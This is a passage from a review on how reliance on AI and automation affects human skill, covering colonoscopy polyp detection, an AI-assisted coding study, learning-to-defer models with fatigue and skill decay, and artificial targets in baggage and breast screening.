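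A letter about the Japanese data, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), raises a different concern, that AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. Doctors found larger adenomas significantly more often without AI, and the rate of invasive cancer was more than double the rate with AI. The letter soundly argues that chance is an unlikely explanation, but the patients were not randomised. Cancers are generally easier to see than small polyps, so a twofold difference may mean that the patients examined without AI were sicker.

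Sánchez's review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single or weakly designed studies and does not establish how large or lasting the harm is. The review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer Through AI-Enhanced Liquid Biopsy, Endoscopy, and Digital Pathology* (2026) calls the studies of deskilling in colonoscopy inconsistent.

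### An aid on the screen is not a deferring model

The AI system in the Polish study never deferred to the doctor, though some papers on formal models of deferral cite the study's result. The system marked places on the screen, and the doctor still performed every procedure and decided what to remove, so the system's coverage, meaning the share of cases it handled alone, was zero.

A deferring system would take whole cases away from the doctor. According to *Ontological deskilling* (2026), the usual reason to expect such delegation to erode skill more is that practitioners lose chances to repeat a task, correct their mistakes and consolidate what they have learned. They would also stop seeing the easy cases, as Nash and colleagues feared for chest X-rays.

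But a deferring system might also do less damage to doctors' habits. Doctors who receive a deferred case have to search all of it without markers, so they have no reason to start waiting for them. The deferral is also a warning that the case may be difficult, and such a warning slightly improved people's accuracy in Bondi and colleagues' experiment.

If a system performed some colonoscopies by itself, its effect on doctors' skill would probably depend on the share it handled. In the second Polish period, the endoscopists averaged about 24 colonoscopies a month each, 11 of them without AI. If the system handled 53% of cases, the share that had AI in Poland, each doctor would still perform 11 a month, all unaided. If the Polish fall came from relying on markers, this arrangement should reduce skill less than the AI assistance did. If the system handled 99% of cases, however, each doctor would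 perform about one colonoscopy every four months, and lack of practice would be a much greater threat than bad habits. The Polish figure of six percentage points is not a good estimate of the loss in either case.

Breast screening is closer to deferral because AI can reduce the number of readings. Sánchez describes MASAI, a randomised Swedish trial in which AI support reduced the reading workload by 44% and raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women. The trial is good evidence for combining radiologists with AI, but like the simulation by Leibig and colleagues, it does not show how the radiologists would read alone after years of the smaller workload.

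### Skill that AI users never learn

The endoscopists in the Polish study already knew how to find adenomas, but AI could prevent people who are still learning from acquiring a skill. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026), a paper on medical training, distinguishes deskilling, the loss of a skill through disuse, from never-skilling, the failure to acquire one. It also describes mis-skilling, in which a learner acquires a flawed skill but appears to have learned properly.

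Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a randomised experiment to test whether programmers fail to learn when they use AI. According to InfoQ (2026), the participants were 52 mostly junior engineers who had used Python at least weekly for a year or more. They had to learn an unfamiliar Python library, Trio, which is used to write programs that handle several tasks at once. Engineer's Codex reports that half could ask an AI chat assistant for help and the other half had only web search and documentation. Everyone completed two coding tasks and then took a quiz.

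The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%, according to the summary *How AI Assistance Impacts the Formation of Coding Skills*. The difference was 0.74 standard deviations (p = 0.01), so the average participant with AI did about as well as someone at the 23rd percentile of the other group. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The gap in scores was largest on debugging questions, which test a skill people need to check a model's code.

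The participants had no skill in Trio to lose, since none of them knew it beforehand. Those who used AI probably scored lower because it spared them useful difficulties. The Decoder's *AI coding tools hurt learning unless you ask why, Anthropic study finds* reports that the group without AI ran into more errors, which apparently helped them understand the library.

Participants' scores seem to have depended on how they used the assistant. InfoQ reports that those who asked it conceptual questions scored 65% or higher, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. But participants chose how to use it, so those who asked conceptual questions may already have been more curious or capable. Participants also took the test right after a single session, and some of the gap might close as they kept using Trio.

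*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared endoscopists who had trained with AI polyp detection with others who had trained conventionally, and found that training with AI improved the quality of their later colonoscopies. The study was retrospective and included only six endoscopists, so individual talent could explain the result. One plausible reason it differs from the programming experiment is that a marker on the screen shows trainees what to look for while they carry out the whole procedure themselves, whereas an assistant that writes the code leaves them little to do.

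Trainees who work with a deferring model do all of the work on the deferred cases, which are often too hard for a beginner, and none on the others. A before-and-after comparison like the Polish one would not reveal what they had failed to learn, because they would have no earlier detection rate to compare against. A hospital would have to compare them with colleagues who had trained on the full range of cases.

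## Calculating deferral when the operator's skill depends on it

If operators get worse when they handle fewer cases, raising a model's coverage also lowers their accuracy on the cases left to them. The basic deferral rule doesn't account for this, because it compares the model with an operator whose accuracy is already known. Several papers from 2026 treat that accuracy as variable. Some consider an operator who tires during a session, and others calculate how much skill remains after long reliance on a model.

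### Operators who tire during a session

FALCON is a deferral method for operators who tire. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, trained it on simulated sessions, rewarding every correct decision by the team. It chooses between model and operator by looking at the case itself and at n, the number of cases the operator has already handled in the session. The simulated operator first warms up:

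accuracy = start + (peak − start) × (n / n_peak)²,

where n_peak is the number of cases after which the operator performs best. From then on the operator tires along an S-shaped curve:

accuracy = floor + (peak − floor) / (1 + e^(k(n − m))),

where m is the midpoint of the decline and k its steepness. In sessions of 200 photographs, operators reached their peak after 5 to 20 deferred cases. With values from the middle of the ranges that Zhang and colleagues used, accuracy falls from 90% at the peak to about 68% by the 75th deferred case and 45% by the 150th.

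Training also keeps the operator's workload between a lower and an upper limit, with a penalty that grows when the operator gets too few or too many cases. A lower limit on human work is unusual in this literature, but Zhang and colleagues use it to hold coverage near a chosen value, not to preserve skill. For a coverage of about 40%, they required the operator to handle between 55% and 65% of cases.

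In tests on four collections of images, FALCON was more accurate than the best of four earlier methods by 0.9 to 3.0 percentage points, averaged over all levels of coverage. Its lead grew from 0.8 points with operators who hardly tired to 5.0 points with operators who tired quickly.

Expert-Drift-Adapted Learning to Defer, Mou and colleagues' method, assumes no particular fatigue curve. A recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from one case to the next, receives each new case and whether the operator's last observed answer was correct. The deferral rule stays the same, except that the operator's chance of answering correctly now depends on time.

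Mou and colleagues tested the method on small photographs, with simulated operators whose accuracy followed the curves of three real online annotators. It raised the team's accuracy by 3.3, 2.2 and 0.9 points compared with a method that ignored time. With the annotators' actual answers, the gains were 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, although the smallest could be due to chance. The annotators were far from typical, since the researchers picked them from 18, out of 2,571, whose accuracy had dropped by more than ten points between the first and second halves of a session.

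Little of the gain came from tracking whether the operator's answers were right. Without that feedback, the method lost at most 0.36 points, because it had learned during training when each annotator's performance tended to decline. Feedback mattered more when an operator departed from the usual pattern.

A second test used chest X-rays and varied the operator's accuracy over a working week, following a pattern from a study of radiology residents. Realistic variation was too small to change any deferral decisions, so Mou and colleagues exaggerated it. Their method then clearly did better than one that ignored time, but they describe the exaggerated curves as a stress test, not an estimate of how radiologists perform.

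Neither method models disuse over months. FALCON resets the operator at the start of each session to imitate a night's rest, and the longest period in Mou and colleagues' experiments is one week. The accuracy of Mou and colleagues' simulated operators depends only on time, so it would be the same whether they received every case or none. In FALCON, accuracy depends on the number of deferred cases, but after the warm-up each one lowers it. The operator is as fresh after watching the model decide 150 cases as at the start of the session, which is hard to reconcile with Mackworth's finding that observers got worse while very little happened.

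When the operator's accuracy falls, both methods give them fewer cases. This is sensible if the operator is tired and will recover with rest, but it would make the problem worse if the operator is out of practice and needs more cases. A system cannot distinguish between the two from a run of mistakes alone.

Rare deferral adds to the difficulty because Mou and colleagues' method gets data on whether the operator was right only from deferred cases. Between handovers, it keeps the last observed result. At 99% coverage, a new result arrives about once every 100 cases on average, and by then the old one may be out of date. Mou and colleagues acknowledge that a system that rarely defers cannot detect when the operator has recovered, and they suggest occasionally deferring a case to check.

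### Skill at a fixed coverage

A model of disuse needs skill that grows with practice and decays without it. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, describe skill S on a scale from 0 to 1. In the simplest version of their model, somebody fixes the coverage c and skill changes at the rate

dS/dt = S(1 − S) × [(1 − c)(1 − S) − D × c × S].

The first term in the square brackets is learning. It grows with the share of cases the person still does and shrinks as skill approaches its maximum. The second is decay, which grows with the share the model has taken over. D is the strength of decay relative to learning, and the factor S(1 − S) keeps skill between 0 and 1. Skill stops changing when the two terms are equal, at

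S = (1 − c) / (1 − c + Dc).

The person's skill ends up at this value unless it starts at exactly 0 or 1. The value is one half when coverage is 1/(1 + D), which is 95% for a D of 0.05 and 33% for a D of 2, the default in Huang and Vishnoi's plots.

To estimate mistakes with the formula, we have to convert skill into accuracy. Suppose, using invented values for illustration, that D = 0.05 and accuracy on deferred cases is h = 0.5 + 0.4 × S. Accuracy then ranges from 50% for an operator with no skill left to 90% for a perfectly practised one.

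| Coverage | Operator's skill | Accuracy per handover | Operator's errors per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.95 | 0.88 | 60 |
| 90% | 0.69 | 0.78 | 22 |
| 95% | 0.51 | 0.71 | 15 |
| 99% | 0.17 | 0.57 | 4 |

As coverage rises, the operator becomes steadily less accurate on each handover but makes fewer mistakes in total, because the number of handovers falls faster than accuracy does. Disuse still adds errors. At 99% coverage, an operator with the accuracy in the first row would make about one error per 1,000 cases instead of four. If the model handles the extra cases well, the team is better off despite the operator's lost skill. But if each handover is an emergency, the operator in the last row fails in more than two out of five.

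The formula bases skill on the share of cases the person handles, not the number, which is a weakness when handovers are rare. A moderator who receives 1% of 100,000 posts a month would end up with the same skill as one who receives 1% of 1,000, despite getting a hundred times as much practice. This happens because skill in the model decays with each case the AI handles, whereas forgetting is usually thought to depend on the time since the last practice. The formula is therefore better suited to comparing levels of coverage within one job than to comparing jobs.

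### One more case for the model

The usual way to decide who should take a case is to compare the model's error rate with the operator's. If the operator's skill depends on the share of cases the model takes, the decision also has to account for the practice the operator loses each time the model takes one.

Let E(c) be the team's errors as a share of all cases. It is the sum of the model's errors on the cases it keeps and the operator's errors, (1 − c)(1 − h(c)), where the accuracy h(c) now depends on coverage. Suppose coverage rises slightly, and the model's error rate on the extra cases is e. Three things happen for each case moved. The team gains e errors from the model, loses the 1 − h(c) errors the operator would have made, and gains a few more because the operator is now slightly worse at all the remaining handovers. That last amount is (1 − c)|h′(c)|, where h′(c) is the rate at which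 accuracy changes with coverage. The move reduces errors only if

e < [1 − h(c)] − (1 − c)|h′(c)|.

The last term is the practice value of a case, which is how much handling it improves the operator's other decisions. In the illustration, |h′(c)| is 0.4D / (1 − c + Dc)², which gives the following limits.

| Coverage | Operator's error rate | Practice value | Model's error rate must be below |
|---|---|---|---|
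| 50% | 11.9% | 3.6% | 8.3% |
| 90% | 22.4% | 9.5% | 12.9% |
| 95% | 29.5% | 10.5% | 19.0% |
| 99% | 43.3% | 5.6% | 37.6% |

Practice value makes the test stricter for the model at every level of coverage. At 50% coverage, a model with a 10% error rate on the next case would be less likely to err than the operator but would still fail the test. The highest error rate that passes rises with coverage because the operator gets worse, so a model that fails at 50% coverage can pass at 95% without improving.

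Checking one case at a time can lead to the wrong answer. Suppose the model already handles the easier 500 of every 1,000 cases and would get 10% of the other 500 wrong. At 50% coverage, the operator makes 60 errors on those 500. At 90% coverage, the operator and model together make 62 errors on them. If the model took all 500, it would make only 50. Full automation is best here, but a cautious designer raising coverage in small steps would see errors rise and turn back before reaching it.

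With an error rate of 15%, the answer reverses. Full automation produces 75 errors, so the well-practised operator at 50% coverage is better. But a designer who starts at 95% coverage has an unpractised operator and a total of 82 errors. The test there favours still more automation, since 15% is below 19%, so the designer would never discover that returning to 50% would eventually remove more than a quarter of the errors. The operator needs time to regain the skill, and the team may do worse until then.

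In both examples the worst choices are middle levels of coverage, where the operator still handles many cases but has lost much of the skill to do so. Real cases are less uniform, and the model's error rate normally rises as it takes on harder ones, which can make a middle level of coverage the best choice.

With D = 2, intermediate coverage is far worse. An operator who does everything makes 100 errors per 1,000 cases. If a flawless model takes a third of the cases, the operator's skill falls to one half and accuracy to 70%, and the remaining 667 cases produce 200 errors, twice as many as without the model. The model has to handle more than 78% of cases before total errors drop below 100. At 90% coverage, the practice value of a case is only about two percentage points, since one more case does little for an operator who has already lost nearly all skill. A designer who assumed D = 2 would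 therefore automate either almost all cases or almost none.

The comparison does not apply when the model cannot do the deferred case at all. On Air France 447, the autopilot disconnected because it had lost reliable airspeed. Nobody could choose to leave it in charge, so there was no error rate e to compare with the pilots' own. In such situations, practice has to come from cases the system could have handled. The same formula compares the practice value of giving the operator one of these cases with the added error, which is the operator's error rate minus the model's.

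When handovers are very rare, that value is small unless each one is serious. In the illustration with D = 0.05, it is about 0.8 percentage points at 99.9% coverage, because so few handovers benefit. The unpractised operator's error rate on the practice case would be about 49%. If the model would have made no error on that case, practice on live cases is worthwhile only when a mistake at a handover is at least 64 times as bad as a mistake on a routine case. That could easily be true in a cockpit but may not be in content moderation. The calculation is very different for practice in a simulator, where mistakes are harmless.

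### The work needed to keep skill constant

The marginal rule gives the best coverage for a given pattern of decay. A manager might ask the simpler question of how much work people must do to keep their skill from falling. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) studies a firm whose AI system is better than its workers but sometimes fails. The firm chooses the level of engagement, meaning the share of the work it routes through a worker. When the AI fails, the worker has to do the task alone.

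Let x be engagement, p the probability that the AI fails, f the rate of learning and g the rate of erosion. In each period, learning closes a fraction f × x × p(1 − p) of the gap between the worker's skill and the AI's. Erosion widens the gap by a fraction g(1 − x)(1 − p). Setting the two equal gives the engagement that keeps skill constant:

x = g / (f × p + g).

With f = 1 and g = 0.05, again invented values, a worker needs 33% engagement if the AI fails 10% of the time and 83% if it fails 1% of the time. Under this formula, a more reliable AI therefore requires more human involvement, which resembles Bainbridge's final irony.

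The result depends heavily on where the worker's learning comes from. Singh and colleagues calculate learning by multiplying the chance that the AI fails by the chance that it works. They reason that workers learn little from an AI that never produces anything useful, and get no practice at taking over from one that never fails. In their model, workers therefore learn less as failures become rare, even if they are engaged in every case.

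But people probably also learn something from checking correct output. Suppose they learn a fifth as much from a correct output as from a failure. The p in the formula then becomes p + 0.2(1 − p), and the engagement needed is about 15% at a failure rate of 10% and 19% at a failure rate of 1%. The engagement needed still rises as the AI becomes more reliable, but hardly enough to matter.

If workers do their share of cases without seeing the AI's answer, their learning should not depend on its failures. A moderator who judges a post alone gets the same practice whether or not the model would have been right. With the same values of f and g, less than 5% engagement is then enough at either failure rate. So the kind of work people do may matter much more than the AI's reliability. Singh and colleagues give a more general formula that allows for other patterns of learning, and they state the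 condition under which the required engagement rises with reliability.

The formula also applies only to workers who are less skilled than the AI. In this model, workers who match or exceed the AI keep their skill whatever they do. This assumption suits deferral poorly, because the cases most worth handing over are those the operator handles better than the AI.

A firm may not provide the engagement its workers need. In the single-firm version of the model, the firm engages workers less when it expects fewer failures, because it will seldom have to rely on them. Greater reliability therefore increases the engagement workers need but gives the firm less reason to provide it. Competition for staff can give the firm a reason to keep workers involved, especially the more skilled ones, because they could leave for jobs that teach them more.

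*The Institutional Window* (Bauer, 2026), a working paper on contract law and AI, uses the same formula and calls the result a "reliability paradox". It gives a required engagement of 92% for radiology, with a failure rate of 10%, and 75% for software development, with a failure rate of 30%. These figures require skill to erode about as fast as people learn (g/f of roughly 1.15 and 0.9), while the example above assumed that it erodes a twentieth as fast. Bauer also takes failures to be "the only learning events". Bauer presents the 92% as part of an illustrative calibration, not as an estimate, so a hospital should not plan its staffing around it.

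### When reliance responds to performance

So far someone has chosen the coverage and left it there. In practice, people hand over more work to a system that does better than they do. Huang and Vishnoi's full model includes this. If A is the AI's skill on the same scale as S, coverage changes at the rate

dc/dt = κ × c(1 − c) × [(1 − S)² − (1 − A)²],

where κ sets how quickly people adjust. The squared terms are the losses from human and AI work. When the person does worse than the AI, coverage rises, and when the person does better, it falls.

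Loss of skill and reliance on the AI now reinforce each other. As a person practises less and gets worse, the AI looks better by comparison and takes over more cases. Likewise, a person who practises more gets better and hands over fewer cases, which leaves more to practise on. Almost every starting point leads to one of two stable outcomes, in which the person either has full skill and never relies on the AI or has no skill and always relies on it. Two people with nearly equal skill can end up at opposite extremes because one relied on the AI slightly more at the start.

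A boundary separates the starting points that lead to each outcome. It passes through a point where the person is exactly as skilled as the AI and coverage is at the level that keeps that skill constant. From the earlier formula, this coverage is (1 − A) / (1 − A + DA). With D = 0.05, it is 95% for an AI with a skill of 0.5 and 69% for one with a skill of 0.9. People with less skill can cross the boundary at lower coverage, so beginners are more at risk. Huang and Vishnoi prove that improving the AI never moves the boundary in the person's favour.

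They also prove that someone who starts out less skilled than the AI will eventually perform worse with it than without it, even if it helps at first. This follows largely from the assumption that a person who practises alone ends up perfect, so any imperfect AI must eventually fall behind them. If human skill instead levelled off below the AI's, permanent reliance would reduce performance only when the AI stopped working.

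The outcome with no skill is also an extreme case. If people learn from the AI's output while they rely on it, they keep some skill, though less than the AI has. Huang and Vishnoi found two competing outcomes in this and several other variants, partly through simulation.

A deferring model could create the same loop without anyone deciding to rely on it more. If engineers regularly retrain it on the operator's recent accuracy, an operator who has lost skill will receive fewer cases and lose more skill. Deferring case by case should weaken the loop, because operators keep any type of case on which they are still better than the model. Huang and Vishnoi's equations have only one skill and one level of reliance, so they do not include this protection.

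*The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) uses a similar pair of equations but adds social pressure to use AI. In its model, people need some remaining skill to relearn, so someone who has lost nearly all of it recovers extremely slowly. The researchers simulated populations with AI systems of different capability, measured relative to a human expert. Average human capability was 0.59 when the AI's was 0.85, but only 0.16 at 0.90 and 0.05 at 0.95.

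This cliff, at around 0.85, depends on chance events in the simulation, which push individuals across the boundary. In the equations without randomness, the full-skill outcome remains stable until the AI matches an expert, so the cliff's location depends partly on how much random variation the simulation contains.

Park and colleagues also simulated a practice quota that required people to do 20% of tasks without AI. It left them with 92% more capability than a baseline in which the AI already failed 5% of the time. The 92% is a gain relative to that baseline, not the share of capability people kept. Since capability cannot exceed 1, the baseline must have been below about 0.52. If it was 0.16, the quota would have raised capability only to about 0.31.

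In Huang and Vishnoi's formula, people who do 20% of cases themselves keep a skill of 0.83 if the decay rate D is 0.05, but only 0.11 if D is 2. We therefore need data on the decay rate to tell whether a 20% quota is generous or nearly useless.

### A better checker and a weaker reserve

An organisation can also deliberately let skill decline, after counting all the costs. In *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, Gan and Gan (2026) model an organisation whose staff look for errors using an automated checker that is sometimes unavailable. Staff lose part of their skill each period, and the organisation can pay for practice and training that take effect in the next period. It chooses the spending that minimises the total expected cost of training and missed errors.

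The model uses the sensitivity measure d′ from signal detection theory. Evidence from independent sources adds up in squares:

d′² = baseline + human skill + checker.

The baseline is what people can detect without special training. Detection depends on the total of this baseline, the operator's skill and the evidence from the checker, so extra skill adds little when the checker already provides plenty. Gan and Gan simulated three checkers that differed only in how informative they were, and made each one fail after a long period of normal work.

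| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors detected with checker | When it first fails | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

The organisation with the best checker keeps no routine practice, and its staff detect only 21.5% of errors when the checker first fails. With the skill of the best-practised staff, they would detect 75%. But while the checker works, that skill would raise detection only from 99.3% to about 99.9%, so the organisation saves money by giving up the skill if failures are rare.

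Averaged over long periods with and without the checker, the organisation with the best checker also misses fewer errors, 8.8% compared with 15.0% for the organisation with the worst. During failures alone, it misses more, 41.3% compared with 23.0%. An organisation that cares about the average should therefore accept the higher miss rate during failures, provided errors are no more frequent or serious then, but one that must perform adequately in every failure should not. In the simulation, requiring the organisation to detect at least half of errors whenever the checker fails adds about 15% to costs with the best checker and nothing with the other two.

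The simulated organisation bears all the harm from every missed error, so carelessness does not explain why it keeps so little skill in reserve. An organisation that bears only 30% of the harm keeps even less. With the intermediate checker, its staff detect 23% of errors at the start of a failure instead of 50%.

Staff in this model also have time to recover. Practice resumes as soon as the checker fails, and most of the difference between the organisations disappears within ten periods. A software team may be able to tolerate that wait, but in an aircraft the handover is over before retraining could begin. Gan and Gan calculate the reserve of skill needed to cover a delay in retraining. If staff lose 10% of their skill each period and new training takes four periods to have an effect, they must start with 1 / 0.9³, or about 1.37, times the skill they need.

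Organisations can partly compensate by having staff flag cases on weaker evidence. If the staff with the best checker wrongly flag 20% of sound cases instead of 5%, they detect 50.6% of errors at the start of a failure. The extra false alarms take time to investigate, but the organisation only has to tolerate them while the checker is down.

### Estimating the rate of decay

None of these papers measures the strength of decay, or the rates of learning and erosion, for pilots or air traffic controllers. Park and colleagues estimate that pilots lose 0.2% of their capability a month, but they fitted this rate to a single result. They report that 38% of pilots in a simulator study failed basic tasks, and they treat this as a 38% loss of capability over 240 months of flying with an autopilot. The share of people who fail a test is not the average loss of skill, and any curve with one adjustable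 rate can pass through one point. Park and colleagues acknowledge that this fit leaves no data to test the model.

Park and colleagues' figure for medicine, 2% a week, comes from the Polish colonoscopy study, which did not involve deferral and may not have measured a loss of skill. They also fitted their model to mathematics scores from 15 countries, using internet adoption as a stand-in for reliance on technology. That fit cannot give a decay rate for an operator who receives rare handovers.

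Measuring decay would require following the same people over time. Huang and Vishnoi propose recording how much each person delegates and regularly giving them tasks to do alone. Gan and Gan similarly suggest repeated unaided tests on new cases, with records of how much each person has practised in between. Comparing each score with the previous one and with the amount of practice separates retained skill from skill gained through practice.

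The tests would have to be large. Gan and Gan calculate that 100 cases with errors and 100 without would estimate the intermediate organisation's d′² with a standard error of about 0.8. One period without practice would lower its staff's d′² by only about 0.37. Comparing two tests could distinguish that loss from chance only if each test had roughly 3,700 cases of each kind, so an organisation would have to wait longer between tests or combine results from many people.

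## Adding artificial events and handing tasks back on purpose

An organisation can give its operators more to do between handovers by inserting artificial cases among the real ones, or by handing back work that the system could have done itself. Psychologists have tested artificial cases mainly in visual searches such as baggage screening, and the handing back of tasks in flight simulations. These experiments measured attention over minutes or hours, so they provide little evidence about skills that fade over months.

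### Rare targets in X-ray images

In 2005, the psychologists Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had 12 people look for tools among other objects on a noisy background. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. Wolfe and other colleagues repeated the experiment in 2007 with realistic X-ray images of luggage. Participants missed 20% of the targets when half the bags contained one and 46% when 2% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, where prevalence is the share of images that contain a target.

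When targets are rare, people demand stronger evidence before reporting one and give up searching sooner. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of baggage screening, they also look directly at fewer of the objects in each image. Some misses in easy searches are slips, in which people press "no target" out of habit. Letting people correct their answers removes these slips but doesn't solve the problem in difficult searches.

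*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a prevalence of 1% to 30% and one of 40% to 60%. When targets were rare, people's criterion for reporting one was stricter by 1.8 standard deviations, but their sensitivity did not reliably change. Professionals and novices did not clearly differ. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies tended to report larger effects and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had usable data.

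Feedback after every image made the shift about one standard deviation larger than it was without feedback. Caruso and colleagues suggest this is because nearly all feedback in a low-prevalence search confirms that there was nothing to find. Without feedback, people may start to doubt their idea of the target, and in some classification tasks they then report a rare category too often. Pesenti and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for their galaxy results.

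### Short bursts of frequent targets

According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried several remedies in the 2007 study, including slower responses and a second searcher, but only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved the detection of rare ones.

Participants first practised on 300 bags, half of which contained a target. They then searched 1,000 bags at a prevalence of 2%, without feedback. The researchers interrupted this search with ten bursts of 40 extra bags, half with a target, and gave feedback on each answer. Participants no longer missed a larger share of targets in the low-prevalence bags than in the bursts, but false alarms increased and sensitivity stayed about the same. Participants also had to search 400 extra bags to improve their detection of 20 targets.

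*Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) tested people who had trained for the job. According to Hopkin's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, the screeners searched five sets of bags, and only the fourth contained many banned objects. They detected more in that set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth, where banned objects were rare again. Practice on the first four sets may also have contributed to the improvement in the fifth.

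Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, report that bursts improved professionals' sensitivity and also made them more willing to report targets, both in this study and in another with specialists who examine cells for cervical cancer. They suggest that bursts improve sensitivity only where low prevalence has reduced it, and that whether it has depends on the images.

The benefit of a burst wears off within a few dozen images, according to Chen and Howe. An operator who checks one decision a minute would therefore need another burst roughly every hour.

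The frequent targets also have to resemble the rare ones. In the 2007 study, frequent water bottles did not help people find rare guns, although frequent tools did help them find another, rarer tool. The tool result partly contradicts the claim that only bursts worked. CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, notes that people searching for two kinds of target still tend to miss the rarer one. Inserting common errors may therefore do little to help operators catch unusual ones.

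### Threat image projection

Airports insert artificial targets during real baggage screening. Threat image projection software adds a stored picture of a weapon to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. The screener has to respond as if the weapon were real. The software then reveals that the image was artificial and records whether the screener caught it.

These records are useful for comparing screeners because the airport knows how many artificial threats each one saw, while nobody knows how many real threats got through. A rising detection rate for inserted pictures doesn't prove that screeners find more real weapons, because they may have learned to recognise the stored pictures or the traces left when the software adds them to the image of a bag.

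An older training experiment suggests that a small collection of stored weapons could train screeners to find little else. *Airport baggage screeners may need continuing education, study indicates*, from innovations-report, describes how 16 young adults practised finding knives in X-rayed luggage. They became more efficient, but the improvement did not carry over when the researchers changed the sizes of the knives.

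The number of inserted pictures matters too. If software added a weapon to one bag in 50, screeners would work at about the prevalence at which volunteers in the 2007 study missed almost half the targets. They might still do better than with no insertions, because real threats are much rarer than that. Caruso and colleagues found that the criterion changed roughly in proportion to prevalence, but few of the experiments tested prevalences below 1%. If the software inserts so few pictures, it might mainly measure screeners' performance without improving it much.

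An airport could measure how inserted pictures affect the detection of real threats by randomly assigning screeners different insertion rates, then sending testers through with hidden mock weapons. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 95% among baggage screeners. That figure shows how badly screening can fail, but not whether inserted pictures help, because it doesn't compare screeners who saw different numbers of them.

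### Test cases that people know about

Chen and Howe wanted to know whether artificial cases could replace the second reader in breast screening. In Victoria, Australia, two radiologists examine every mammogram, and a third settles disagreements. Because screeners and radiologists would soon learn that some of their cases were artificial, Chen and Howe told their participants in advance.

The participants were students and other young adults, who looked for a letter T in one experiment and a blurred disc resembling a tumour in the other. Under double screening, two people searched each image, and 4% of the images contained a target. Under the alternative, one person searched each image, and the researchers used the time saved to add artificial images that always contained a target. This raised the prevalence to 44%, which takes about seven artificial images for every ten real ones. Participants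 received feedback only on the artificial images.

Single readers given artificial cases reported more of the real targets than under double screening, but they also raised more false alarms. Neither experiment provided convincing evidence of better sensitivity, and Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial. Double screening is a demanding comparison because a second reader also helps find targets, so the experiments don't show how much a single reader gains from artificial cases compared with working alone without them.

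The workload was equal only in the number of images. In the experiment with letters, people took an average of 22.8 seconds to decide there was no target, compared with 13.5 seconds under double screening. A hospital that replaced its second readers with artificial images might therefore need more time from each remaining reader.

The criterion changed even though all the participants knew why the extra images were there, so organisations don't seem to need secret tests to get this effect. Participants could not tell which images were artificial as they searched, so they had to treat every image as if it might well contain a target.

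### Artificial errors for a deferring model

Deferred cases often contain more targets than ordinary ones. Cancer might be present in 0.5% of the images in a breast screening programme, according to *How one block of trials influences the next*, but in a much larger share of those that a first reader found suspicious. If a model defers for similar reasons, an operator who receives only deferred cases may not face low prevalence at all. Low prevalence is the greatest problem for an operator who checks the model's own decisions for silent errors.

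The earlier invented example had 270 silent errors among 9,000 decisions, a prevalence of 3%. Suppose the organisation inserts artificial errors. The table is for an operator who has a sensitivity d′ of 2, adjusts fully to the new prevalence, and treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad.

| Errors as a share of all decisions shown | Artificial errors added | Real errors caught, out of 270 | Correct decisions questioned, out of 8,730 |
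|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0 | 62 | 27 |
| 20% | about 1,900 | 168 | 395 |
| 50% | about 8,500 | 227 | 1,385 |

Raising the prevalence to 20% adds about 3.5 false alarms for each additional real error caught. Raising it from 20% to 50% adds about 17 for each one, and by then the operator has almost twice as many decisions to check. The increase to 50% might be worthwhile for a content moderator who can dismiss a false alarm in seconds, but in cancer screening a false alarm can mean further tests for a healthy person.

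Bursts would need fewer artificial errors because their effect lasts for a while after they end. If bursts also improved sensitivity, as they did among the newly trained screeners, the operator could catch more errors with fewer false alarms than the table shows.

The organisation should give feedback on the artificial errors but be careful with routine feedback, because an operator who is told after every check that the model was right learns very precisely how rare errors are. In the 2007 experiment, people received feedback only during the bursts, so they probably used the bursts to judge how common targets were.

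Managers could also make operators more suspicious by giving them false feedback. Caruso and colleagues describe two experiments that tried this. In one, researchers told people they had missed targets in images that contained none. In the other, researchers exaggerated people's misses in a simulated mammogram search. Both made people more willing to report a target, but the second made them too willing. False feedback would also be a poor way to train operators, because those who discovered it would have reason to ignore true corrections.

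Openly announced test cases carry a similar but smaller risk, because an operator who finds something alarming may assume it is another test and respond less urgently. To prevent this, the system should reveal that a case was artificial only after the operator has fully responded to it.

### Ten minutes of manual work

Returning a task to the operator requires no artificial cases. Molloy and Parasuraman's participants noticed engine malfunctions better when they controlled the engines themselves. In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested whether a short period of manual control would help people monitor the automation afterwards.

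In three 30-minute sessions, participants again did tracking and fuel management by hand while supervising automated engine monitoring. After 40 minutes, in the middle of the second session, one group took over the engine task for ten minutes. In a second group, only those who had been detecting too few failures did so. In a third group, the task stayed automated throughout.

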